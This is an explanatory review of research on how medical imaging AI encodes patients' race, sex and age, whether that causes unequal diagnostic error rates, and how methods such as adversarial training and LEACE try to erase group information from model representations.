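This explanation works less well for X-rays, where predicting race from recorded diseases scores at most 0.61 and predicting it from the images scores 0.97 or more. Heart ultrasound may contain less information about race. The videos were also only 112 × 112 pixels, smaller than the size at which the X-ray networks began to do worse.

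### How and where staff take the image

Segregation could allow a network to predict race even if patients' bodies did not differ. Suppose 80 per cent of a town's Black patients and 20 per cent of its White patients go to the northern clinic, whose machine makes slightly darker images. A network that could identify only which machine took each image would predict race with an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.80.

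Gichoya and colleagues tested whether differences between machines explain how networks predict race by training networks on images from one hospital location and one type of equipment. The networks still predicted race well, so those differences cannot be the whole explanation. Performance fell on digitised copies of X-rays, which suggests that how an image is captured has some influence.

Staff may also image patients differently within one hospital. In an anteroposterior view, the beam enters through the front of the chest, often because the patient is too ill to stand and staff are using a portable machine at the bedside. In a posteroanterior view, it enters through the back of a standing patient. Sutariya and Petersen report that, in a 2024 study, Lotter found such acquisition settings to be major contributors to the recognition of race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging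 models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lotter also reduced the difference in underdiagnosis between racial groups by setting a separate diagnostic threshold for each view. Separate thresholds could have this effect if a model's disease scores are lower in one view and some groups have more of their images taken in that view.

View position alone is a weak predictor of race. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that 75.9 per cent of images of White patients were anteroposterior, compared with 72.1 per cent for Asian, 68.9 per cent for Black and 66.1 per cent for Hispanic patients. With these shares, view position would distinguish White from Black patients with an AUROC of only 0.535. If it matters as much as Lotter found, it probably matters in combination with other image properties.

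In the same study, the researchers also looked for visible attributes that changed with a network's race prediction. X-rays with a higher score for "Black" had more conspicuous bones, lower collarbones relative to the top of the lungs, and a smaller upper lung volume. The researchers know of no racial difference in lung volume, which they note tends to vary with behaviour and environment. The position of the collarbones could also depend on how the patient sat or stood.

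Two other studies suggest that models use incidental properties of the images. *RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. A comparison of White and Asian patients suggested that a network had relied on contextual cues instead of anatomy. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that training on randomly altered copies of images made race harder to detect. The networks may have relied on brightness or positioning, but such alterations can also obscure real differences between bodies.

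### Sex and age

Sex and age are associated with known anatomical differences that a network could detect. Hearts change with age and differ between men and women, as Duffy and colleagues point out, whereas standard ultrasound measurements of the heart hardly vary by race. Gichoya and colleagues cite studies in which networks predicted sex, age and smoking status from retinal photographs. The experiments used sex as recorded in medical files and did not examine gender identity.

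Predictions of sex and age also carry over from one country to another better than predictions of race do. *Lost in Translation* (2026) describes classifiers trained on three American chest X-ray datasets and applied to X-rays from other countries. The sex and age classifiers worked well across countries, but the race classifiers' output differed substantially from what national censuses would suggest. Gichoya and colleagues had found that race predictions carried over between hospitals, but all of those hospitals were American.

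Census figures are a rough standard, because hospital patients are not a random sample of a country's population. Many people outside the United States would also not describe themselves in American racial categories. This mismatch makes the test less precise, but it also helps explain the result, since a race classifier learns the categories used where its labels come from.

### Models trained without race labels

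A model can encode race without training on race labels or medical images. Four of the six models that Kim and colleagues probed had learned only from general image collections, and their representations still encoded race.

In *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings*, Zheng, Jacobs and Parekh (2024) obtained similar results for lung CT scans. They probed CT Foundation, a Google model that they describe as self-supervised. The table compares AUROCs from linear probes, though the racial groups differ between studies.

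| Model | Images | Race | Sex | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-ray | 0.78 | 1.00 | Askari and Golnari |
| DINOv2 | Chest X-ray | 0.76 | 0.98 | Askari and Golnari |
| BiomedCLIP | Chest X-ray | 0.68 | 0.89 | Askari and Golnari |
| Average of six models | Chest X-ray | 0.83 | 0.94 | Kim and colleagues |
| CT Foundation | Chest CT | 0.88 | 1.00 | Zheng and colleagues |

Training on medical images made little difference to how well a model encoded race. RAD-DINO scored only slightly higher than DINOv2, which was trained on general images, and this advantage may be inflated because RAD-DINO's training data included the X-rays used in the test.

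CT Foundation encodes race fairly strongly, although Zheng and colleagues conclude that its representations allow accurate predictions of sex and age but not of race. Their classifier correctly identified only 18 per cent of Black patients' scans, but about 94 per cent of the scans came from White patients, so a classifier makes few errors if it labels almost everyone White. The AUROC for Black patients, which this imbalance does not affect, was 0.86, although only 330 of the 11,421 test scans came from Black patients.

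Models designed for many tasks may encode more about race than those trained for one disease. *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of 127,118 X-rays in which a general-purpose model's features differed significantly between men and women and between Asian and Black patients. Sutariya and Petersen add that such differences were larger in that model than in one trained for a single disease.

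Even the general-purpose models seem to retain only part of the information about race in the images. On Stanford X-rays, a network trained to predict race scored 0.98, while a linear probe on RAD-DINO scored 0.78. When Askari and Golnari compared a non-linear probe with a similarly fitted linear one, both scored 0.80. The missing information is therefore either absent from RAD-DINO's representation or too hard for a small probe to extract.

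### Why none of this makes race biological

A patient's recorded race can correlate with equipment, medical care, environment, ancestry and body measurements all at once. A network can combine signals from all of these factors without distinguishing between them, and researchers can separate only some of the factors with existing datasets.

| Possible source | Whether the data can separate it |
|---|---|
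| Hospital and machine | Mostly, by using images from one location and one type of equipment |
| View and exposure | Partly, because datasets often record the view but not every setting |
| Disease | Partly, because diagnoses are incomplete and less detailed than images |
| Body measurements | Partly, because body mass index leaves out most of a person's build |
| Living conditions, work and past care | Hardly, because imaging datasets seldom record them |
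| Ancestry | No, because these datasets contain no genetic information |

The experiments therefore cannot show whether ancestry contributes to the signal. Some body measurements may vary with ancestry, and a network could detect those differences. This would still not make the racial categories biological, because measurements overlap between groups and institutions set the boundaries between the categories. Gichoya and colleagues, who define race as a social, political and legal construct, cite research that found more genetic variation within races than between them.

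Physical differences can also have social causes. If Black patients develop more kidney disease because of worse living conditions or medical care, the disease may alter their hearts in ways that show up on a scan. A network that detected those changes would be detecting a real physical difference, but not an inherited racial trait. To separate the effects of ancestry from those of living conditions, researchers would need images from people whose ancestry, past addresses and medical care are on record, preferably in several countries with different racial categories.

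## Whether encoded group membership causes unequal errors

Showing that a network encodes race does not show that it uses race, or that it makes more errors for one group as a result. Researchers have tested these two further claims most closely with chest X-rays, because two large public collections, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and CheXpert from Stanford, come with patients' recorded race.

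### Ill patients whom a model calls healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on about 707,000 X-rays from Boston, Stanford and the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). One output was "no finding", meaning that the X-ray shows none of the diseases on a list. A group's underdiagnosis rate is the share of its ill patients whose X-rays the network labels "no finding".

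On the Boston X-rays, this rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients, women, patients under 20 and patients with Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women.

The networks were also less likely to wrongly report disease in healthy members of these groups. This suggests they were biased towards labelling these patients healthy, since both kinds of error should have been more common if the X-rays were simply harder to read. CheXzero, which learned from reports instead of disease labels, shows the same pattern of more missed disease and fewer false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that its underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points.

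On the NIH X-rays, men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. This exception may not mean much, because that hospital admits only people with illnesses it is studying and the test included few patients over 80. The labels are a more serious problem. A program extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for all groups. The reports may also omit illnesses that doctors missed. If the network misses the same illness, its answer counts as correct, so the true underdiagnosis rate could be higher than the measured one.

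A different measure can also reverse the ranking of groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young patients are ill, and a network labels 30 of them as healthy, along with 630 patients who are healthy. Of 1,000 older patients, 500 are ill, and the network labels 100 of them as healthy, along with 400 who are healthy. The underdiagnosis rate is higher for the young patients, at 30 per cent compared with 20 per cent for the older ones. But only 4.5 per cent of the young patients labelled as healthy are ill, compared with 20 per cent of the older ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this kind of reversal for both age and sex.

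### What a successful probe leaves open

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues did not test whether the networks used race. Even if a probe had recovered race from the networks' features, that would not have shown that the networks used it, as Glocker and colleagues warn.

Suppose that, in a representation with two entries, illness raises both entries by 1, while membership of group B raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. If the network detects disease by adding the entries, illness raises the sum by 2 and group membership cancels out, but a probe that subtracts the second entry from the first identifies the group perfectly. In another network, the disease and group directions might be the same, so the disease score would differ by group, even though the probe could score equally well on both networks.

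Glocker and colleagues also measured errors, using a single threshold that gave a false-positive rate of 20 per cent over all patients. The table shows results for a network trained and tested on the Boston X-rays. Effusion is fluid around the lungs. "Matched" means the researchers resampled the test patients so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates.

| | White | Asian | Black |
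|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding": AUROC | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| "No finding": false positives | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| "No finding": false positives, matched | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Effusion: AUROC | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Effusion: false positives | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| Effusion: false positives, matched | 22% | 22% | 16% |

The error rates differ between groups, although the AUROCs are nearly equal. A network trained at Stanford gave almost the same false-positive rates for "no finding" on the Boston patients, at 19, 19 and 25 per cent. Glocker and colleagues therefore suspect that the differences come from the test patients rather than from a bias in each network. But both networks could have learned the same bias.

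Matching nearly removed the difference for "no finding" but not for effusion. The number of ill patients in a group does not by itself affect the share that a network misses, so the improvement probably came from matching ages and the mix of diseases. In a study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, the ill patients whom the networks missed were more likely to have lung lesions, and less likely to have effusion, than ill patients in general. A network would miss more cases in a group whose illnesses are harder to see, even if it processed every X-ray in the same way.

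In another experiment, Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together, which forces it to encode race. The gap in false-positive rates for "no finding" between Black and White patients grew from 6 to 9 percentage points on the Boston X-rays but stayed at 2 to 3 points on the Stanford X-rays. Stronger encoding of race therefore accompanied a larger gap at only one of the two hospitals.

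### Encoding and error gaps across thousands of networks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for this link on a larger scale. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, varying the disease, the training method and its settings. They then froze the networks and fitted linear probes to predict age, race, sex, and race and sex combined. Each probe's AUROC measured how well the network encoded that attribute. The fairness gap was the difference between two groups, such as Black and White patients, in the share of ill patients whom the network missed.

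Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts. The correlations don't prove this, because changing the training settings affects much more than encoding. A setting that makes a network learn less about race may also make it worse at detecting disease. The analysis left out networks with an AUROC below 0.7, but the remaining ones could still differ in how well they detect disease.

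*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) describes a direct test, which retrains a network that predicts disease to encode age more or less strongly and checks whether the error gaps between ages change too. The ordinary disease networks in that study encoded age only weakly. Probes predicted age from their features with an average error of 11 to 12 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the mean and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age. The disease networks all still had different error rates for different ages, so weak encoding does not guarantee equal errors.

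### Why corrections at one hospital failed at others

Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared several training methods, some of them designed to reduce the gaps. One changes the weight of each group's images in training. Another, called adversarial training, trains the network to make it hard for a second network to predict the group from its representation. On Boston patients, such methods closed a gap of 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults in the rate of missed cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), with a similar AUROC.

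The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUROC in Boston also had a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. In 8 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston also had clearly smaller gaps elsewhere. The relationship was weak in three combinations and reversed in five.

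The gap between groups' error rates at a new hospital equals the gap at the old hospital plus the difference in how much the move changes each group's error rate. A correction made at the old hospital addresses only the old gap. One network trained at Stanford had almost the same underdiagnosis rate for women and men there. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The two hospitals have very different patients, with about 40 per cent of the Boston X-rays showing no disease, compared with 10 per cent of those from Stanford.

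Stanford is the only outside hospital in the study that recorded race, so the results on race come from testing model transfer between two American hospitals. The evidence of failures for age and sex comes from more hospitals.

Networks chosen for encoding the least about the patient's group had, on average, smaller error gaps between groups at other hospitals than networks chosen for having the smallest gaps in Boston. Adversarial training did best among the methods. These results support the idea that some of the gap comes from using group information, because a link between age and disease at one hospital may not hold at the next.

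### Equal ranking with shifted scores

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues and Glocker and colleagues both found that groups with more errors of one kind tended to have fewer of the other. A simple shift in the scores would produce this pattern. Suppose the scores in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and ill patients score 1.5 points higher on average than healthy ones. The groups differ only in that everyone in group 2 scores 0.5 points higher. With a shared threshold of 1.28, the results are:

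| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of healthy patients | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average score of ill patients | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Healthy patients flagged (false-positive rate) | 10% | 22% |
| Ill patients flagged (sensitivity) | 59% | 76% |

Although the AUROCs are equal, group 2 has more than twice group 1's rate of false alarms, while group 1 has more missed illnesses. Raising the threshold for group 2 to 1.78 would give both groups the same error rates without retraining.

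Lotfinia and colleagues tested how general this pattern is. They fitted linear classifiers to the representations of nine publicly available image models, one for each of 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture, making 117 disease models in total. Each disease model used the same threshold for all patients, set to catch 80 per cent of positive cases in a separate set of X-rays. They measured the difference between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values, and resampled patients to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

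| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median difference in AUROC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Difference in AUROC expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant race difference in false-positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false-positive rate, in percentage points | 12 | 6 |
| Difference in false-positive rate expected by chance | 4 | 3 |

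When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled data from the two hospitals, AUROC differed significantly by race in 40 models. All the Hispanic patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so a difference between the hospitals could look like a difference between races. The chance level in Boston also suggests that much of the 0.069 AUROC gap Kim and colleagues found on X-rays from the same hospital may be noise.

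The results do not show that the models rank patients equally well in every group, because the test Lotfinia and colleagues used could easily have missed moderate differences for small groups. They checked the test by assigning race labels at random and adding noise to the scores of the smallest group. The test detected the resulting difference in AUROC only 25 per cent of the time when the typical difference was 0.042, and 64 per cent of the time when it was 0.078.

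Sensitivity did not differ significantly by race, probably because far fewer patients have a given disease than don't. The evidence for a shift is that in 60 of the 117 Boston models, the group with the lowest false-positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity, compared with about 29 expected by chance. The evidence from Stanford was weaker, with 48 models against 39 expected. Among Boston patients under 40, the models flagged a median of 13 per cent of Hispanic patients without the disease and 28 per cent of White patients without it. They identified 50 per cent of the Hispanic patients with the disease and 70 per cent of the White patients with it.

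The choice of image model made almost no difference to the gap in false positives. The median gap was 9.2 percentage points for the nine public models, 9.6 for models trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each race, and 9.3 for an image model with random weights. The gap therefore appears even when the image model has learned nothing. Race could still play a role, because Glocker and colleagues' probe showed that even an untrained network's representation contains some information about it. The disease classifier on top was trained on labelled X-rays and could use that information.

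### Shortcuts and shared biology

If a model becomes worse at detecting disease after researchers erase group information, there are two possible explanations. Glaucoma, an eye disease that becomes more common with age, shows the difficulty. A model may treat older-looking eyes as ill because most glaucoma patients in its data are old, which is a shortcut. But glaucoma and ageing also change the same part of the eye, so removing the signs of age may remove signs of the disease as well. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, developed a test to tell these explanations apart:

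1. Freeze an image model, train a linear classifier to detect the disease from its representations, and record the AUROC.
2. Find the mean-difference directions for sex and for being 60 or older. Project both out, retrain the classifier and record how much the AUROC falls. This is the cost of erasure.
3. Pair each ill patient with a healthy patient of the same sex and within two years of the same age, then repeat the first two steps on these pairs alone. Age and sex no longer predict the disease, so a shortcut is useless and erasing it should cost nothing. If the disease and ageing change the image in the same way, erasure should still have a cost.
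4. Repeat the erasure after randomly reassigning the patients' ages and sexes. This gives the cost of removing two arbitrary directions, which the test subtracts.
5. Repeat everything with 20 random sets of pairs, because a single set may give a misleading result.

Sharma applied the test to six image models. Three were used to detect glaucoma in two collections of eye photographs, and three to detect cardiomegaly and effusion in the NIH X-rays, for twelve combinations of model, dataset and disease. Erasing age and sex lowered the AUROC in all twelve, by 0.008 to 0.090. The largest drops were on PAPILA, a small collection in which the healthy patients are younger than those with glaucoma.

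Matching on age alone removed the performance drop for PAPILA and left only a negligible one for effusion. A small drop remained for all three cardiomegaly models and for one model on the other eye collection. It disappeared once the pairs also matched on sex, so an auditor who matched only on age would have wrongly attributed it to shared biology. PAPILA provided only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well. Sharma concludes that shortcuts are the best explanation in all twelve cases.

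This conclusion depends on whether the test would detect shared biology. To check, Sharma altered the representations of ill patients to resemble those of older patients. On the eye photographs, the strongest version of this change raised the performance lost to erasure over all patients to 0.125, but the test detected only 0.007 of that loss. On the X-rays, it detected 0.024. The classifier had recovered most of the missing signal from other, correlated directions. The test missed another artificial overlap entirely.

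It also produced false alarms in three of six trials with one of the models, where it indicated shared biology although Sharma had created a pure age shortcut. The false performance loss was as high as 0.005, so Sharma does not interpret losses below that. The losses that remained after matching on both age and sex were all within 0.001 of zero. These results make a large overlap along the two erased directions unlikely, but a more diffuse overlap is still possible.

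A shortcut can improve a model's accuracy and still harm some patients. Among healthy eyes in PAPILA, the ten with the highest glaucoma scores belonged to people who were on average 15 years older than those with the ten lowest. An ophthalmologist found no difference between the two sets in a standard sign of glaucoma. Training one of the models further on PAPILA raised the correlation between score and age in healthy eyes from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, but left the AUROC about the same, so a developer who checked only the AUROC would have missed the change.

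The test covered only age and sex. The NIH X-rays have no race labels, and neither eye collection records ethnicity.

### Erasing age, race and sex together

Askari and Golnari used LEACE, a linear erasure method, to erase all three attributes from the representations of Stanford X-rays, then measured underdiagnosis instead of AUROC. The table shows how many percentage points higher each listed group's underdiagnosis rate was than that of the largest group for the same attribute, averaged over three training runs.

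| Image model | Group | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Under 40 | 16.7 | 5.4 |
| BiomedCLIP | 40 to 60 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| BiomedCLIP | Over 80 | −2.7 | 3.5 |
| BiomedCLIP | Black | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| RAD-DINO | Under 40 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| RAD-DINO | 40 to 60 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| RAD-DINO | Black | 10.6 | 9.6 |

Erasure clearly reduced the gaps for younger patients, especially with BiomedCLIP, and lowered the overall AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. But for patients over 80, it turned an advantage into a disadvantage of about the same size.

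The results for race are inconclusive. With BiomedCLIP, the gap between Black and White patients fell by about half, but the confidence interval for the change included zero. With RAD-DINO, the gap barely changed. The gaps for women and for Asian patients were close to zero before and after.

A model can strongly encode group membership without making unequal errors across those groups. RAD-DINO encodes sex much more strongly than race, but the underdiagnosis gap was near zero for sex and more than 10 points for Black patients.

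Erasing the three attributes together makes it impossible to tell which one caused a change. Black patients in the Stanford data are younger on average than White patients, so erasing age could reduce the racial gap even if the model never used race. The erasure was also incomplete, since a non-linear probe could still identify sex from RAD-DINO with an AUROC of 0.99.

### Which results conflict

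Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from comparing different measures. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, Glocker and colleagues, and Lotfinia and colleagues all found unequal error rates at a shared threshold. The last two studies also compared the AUROC within each group and found no clear differences by race. A model can have unequal error rates and similar AUROCs, as the example with shifted scores shows. For age, however, about half of Lotfinia and colleagues' models also ranked patients better in some groups than in others, which a new threshold cannot correct.

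Studies disagree about whether models that encode more about a patient's group have larger gaps between groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that they did, but Lotfinia and colleagues found the same gap in trained and untrained image models. Sharma also found that how strongly a model encoded an attribute did not predict how much it relied on it. On the PAPILA dataset, a linear probe explained 65 per cent of the variation in age from one model's features and 34 per cent from another's, but erasing the age information reduced the second model's performance more.

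The studies may disagree because they varied different things. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained whole networks to detect disease, so one setting could affect both how much a network learned about age and how much it used that information. The other two studies fitted new classifiers to frozen representations. How much such a classifier uses age depends mainly on how well age predicts the disease in its training data.

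The evidence that models use group information is good for age and reasonable for sex, because removing the information changed the results. The evidence for race is weak. When Kim and colleagues removed the linear trace of race, the model lost almost no accuracy, and the change in the racial gap that Askari and Golnari found could be due to chance. Models clearly make unequal errors by race at a shared threshold, but nobody has shown that encoded race is the cause.

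### What separate thresholds cost

In the example with shifted scores, a higher threshold for group 2 made the error rates equal. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the scores differ. Suppose 10 per cent of group 1 and 19 per cent of group 2 have the disease. Scores that correctly reflect each patient's risk would then differ by exactly the amount in the example:

shift = (ln(0.19/0.81) − ln(0.10/0.90)) / 1.5 ≈ 0.5

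With the shared threshold, the model flags everyone whose risk of disease is at least 20 per cent. With separate thresholds, it still flags patients in group 1 at 20 per cent, but flags those in group 2 only at 34 per cent or above. It would therefore no longer flag a patient in group 2 with a 30 per cent risk, but would still flag a patient in group 1 with a 20 per cent risk.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues observed a similar conflict. Among their networks that predict "no finding", those with more equal error rates across groups had larger differences in calibration between them. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the patients to whom it assigns a 30 per cent risk are ill.

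If the disease is equally common in both groups and the shift comes from something like how staff take the images, separate thresholds correct a distortion and do not have this drawback. It is hard to tell which case applies. In the Boston data, 27 per cent of White patients' X-rays are labelled with effusion, compared with 16 per cent of Black patients' X-rays, which fits with Glocker and colleagues' network flagging Black patients less often. But if doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the recorded rates are wrong too.

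Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several practical problems with setting a separate threshold for each group. A hospital has to know each patient's race when it uses the model, and some patients do not fit the categories or report them differently at different times. Whether the law allows such thresholds is a separate question. Thresholds for small groups are also unreliable. If a hospital sets one to catch 80 per cent of cases using only 50 ill patients, the true rate could easily be 11 percentage points higher or lower. Four racial groups, two sexes and four age bands would require 32 thresholds for each disease.

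When a model ranks the members of one group more accurately than those of another, setting a separate threshold for each group may equalise either the false positive rate or the false negative rate, but not both. Equalising both can require deliberately making worse decisions for the group that the model ranks more accurately. Each hospital would probably also need to reset the thresholds, because the move from Stanford to Boston affected women and men so differently.

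Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test separate thresholds. Lotter's method, which sets a threshold for each X-ray view, does not require patients' race, but it can correct only the part of the race difference that the view explains. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients from the same hospital and with the same view, 102 of the 117 models still had a significant race difference in false positives.

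## Removing group information from representations

Fair representation learning changes a model's representation so that it no longer shows which group a person belongs to. This happens earlier than the use of separate thresholds, which correct a model's decisions after it has scored everyone. Zemel and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the representation should lose whatever identifies members of a protected group "while retaining as much other information as possible" (quoted in Jones and Glocker, 2025, *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*).

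Removing group information is attractive because one organisation often produces a representation and many others build models on it. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls them the data producer and the data consumers. If the representations of two groups have exactly the same distribution, every model built on them makes positive decisions at the same rate in both groups, which is called statistical parity. The producer can therefore ensure statistical parity without knowing what the consumers will predict.

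### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training uses three networks. An encoder turns each input into a representation, a classifier predicts the task label from it, and an adversary predicts the person's group from it. Each prediction has a loss, a number that falls as predictions improve. Training adjusts the adversary to reduce

group loss

and adjusts the encoder and the classifier to reduce

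task loss − λ × group loss

where λ sets how much weight the group receives. Suppose λ is 1, the task loss is 0.50 and the group loss is 0.40, so the difference is 0.10. A change to the encoder raises the task loss to 0.55 and the group loss to 0.69, which is what a coin flip would score. The difference falls to −0.14, so training favours the change even though the task predictions get worse.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how much demographic information adversarial training removes. They trained encoders on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The race labels came from the census-based dialect classifier that Dodge and colleagues also used, so the labels describe dialect more directly than race. Every dataset was balanced, so guessing would be right half the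 time.

During training on sentiment, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0 per cent, which looks like complete removal. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, with the same architecture and on the same tweets. It identified the group with 56.0 per cent accuracy, and with 59.7 per cent on tweets that the encoder had never processed. The other combinations gave similar results:

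| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy without an adversary | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

One likely reason for the leak is that the adversary learns while the encoder keeps changing, whereas the attacker trains on a fixed encoder. Attackers also succeeded on the encoder's own training tweets, so Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the explanation that it had removed the information only from those tweets. Rare words explain part of the leak. They were more common in tweets that nearly all attackers classified correctly, perhaps because training had updated these words' vectors too few times to remove their association with a group.

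Stronger adversaries helped only partly. With an encoder trained to predict sentiment, using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy in predicting race to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the encoder could not learn the sentiment task.

### Removing one direction from word vectors

Projection changes an existing representation without retraining the model. Bolukbasi and colleagues used it to "debias" word vectors. They removed the gender direction from the vector of every word that is not gendered by definition, such as "nurse", and made the two words in pairs such as "she" and "he" equally distant from those words. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues instead trained GloVe vectors to store gender in the last entry, which users can delete.

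Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original vectors, excluding words that are gendered by definition. They then used an unsupervised algorithm to sort the debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations with 92.5 per cent accuracy for the first debiasing method and 85.6 per cent for the second, compared with almost 100 per cent before debiasing. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the gender association of 4,000 others with 88.9 per cent accuracy for the first method and 96.5 per cent for the second.

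Removing the gender direction from word vectors by projection hardly changes the distances between neutral words. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.08 between occupations and the gender direction. Removing that direction from a vector with this cosine takes away 0.6 per cent of its squared length. "Nurse" is then no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A program that screens résumés could learn to favour one set of such words without using the gender direction.

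Gonen and Goldberg chose the most strongly gendered words, so the figures would probably be lower for ordinary vocabulary. Some of the clustering may also be due to topic. The most male words included "rookie" and "journeyman", and the most female included "bra" and "breastfeeding", so a method that separated sport from clothing and childbirth would also score well.

### Repeated projection and LEACE

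If one direction is not enough, researchers can remove more. In 2020, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection, which repeats three steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the group.
2. Project out the direction given by its weights.
3. Fit a new classifier to the result, and continue until it does no better than guessing.

Several rounds are usually necessary because a classifier's weights seldom point exactly along the difference between the group means. Each projection leaves some of that difference in place and also deletes other information. In a test on the language model BERT, reported in *LEACE*, 20 rounds aimed at 18 parts of speech removed 360 of the representation's 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by guessing. The paper's own method, also called LEACE, needed to remove only 17 dimensions.

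LEACE makes the group means equal in one step, which is necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from predicting group membership better than a constant guess. The proof of sufficiency replaces each person's representation with the mean of their group. For a linear score and any convex loss, this replacement cannot raise the average loss. If the group means are equal, everyone then gets the same score, so the classifier does no better than a constant guess.

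There are many ways to equalise the means, and LEACE chooses the one that moves the points least. It rescales the data so that all directions have the same spread and no correlation, projects out the direction linked to the group, and reverses the rescaling. For two groups, the result is

x′ = x − d (d·Σ⁻¹(x − m)) / (d·Σ⁻¹d)

where m is the overall mean, d is the difference between the group means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together.

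Suppose the second entry of a representation is a person's seniority, either 2 or −2, and the first entry is seniority plus 1 for women and seniority minus 1 for men. The women are at (3, 2) and (−1, −2) and the men at (1, 2) and (−3, −2), so d, the women's mean minus the men's mean, is (2, 0). Ordinary projection sets the first entry to 0 for everyone. LEACE moves the points to (2, 2) and (−2, −2), because the second entry can be used to tell how much of the first is due to seniority. The average squared distance moved is 1 with LEACE and 5 with ordinary projection.

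In a test on short biographies represented by BERT, LEACE reduced the accuracy of a profession classifier only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The typical difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the altered representations raised its accuracy to 78.1 per cent, but the difference rose again to 0.158. LEACE had made the average representations of women and men equal, but it evidently left other information that led the refitted classifier to recognise their professions at different rates.

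### What non-linear probes recover

A study by He and colleagues measured how much information about an attribute remains in four image models' representations after LEACE. They erased attributes such as "high cheekbones", as stand-ins for sensitive ones, from representations of celebrity photographs. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance level, as the proof requires. It reached 0.538 to 0.554 on new photographs, because means estimated from a sample are slightly off. A small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903.

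LEACE had removed only one dimension out of 768, and groups with equal means can still differ in ways that a non-linear probe detects.

Newer methods target non-linear information directly. In *MANCE* (2026), Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar train a small neural network to predict the attribute, then move each representation slightly in a direction that weakens the prediction. They repeat this step many times, training a new network every eight rounds because an edit can expose information that the old network did not detect. Each edit follows directions in which nearby unaltered representations also vary, which limits the damage to other concepts. In 119 settings with text and images, the best version leaked less information about the attribute than the strongest earlier method at the same limits on damage. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that its method removed gender from GloVe vectors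 almost completely.

Such results cover only the probes that researchers tried. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can stop every non-linear probe without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) use an encoder to produce an erased representation and a decoder to rebuild the original from it and the group label. They prove that under ideal conditions, where the reconstruction is perfect and the erased representation is statistically independent of the group, the encoder removes only the group information.

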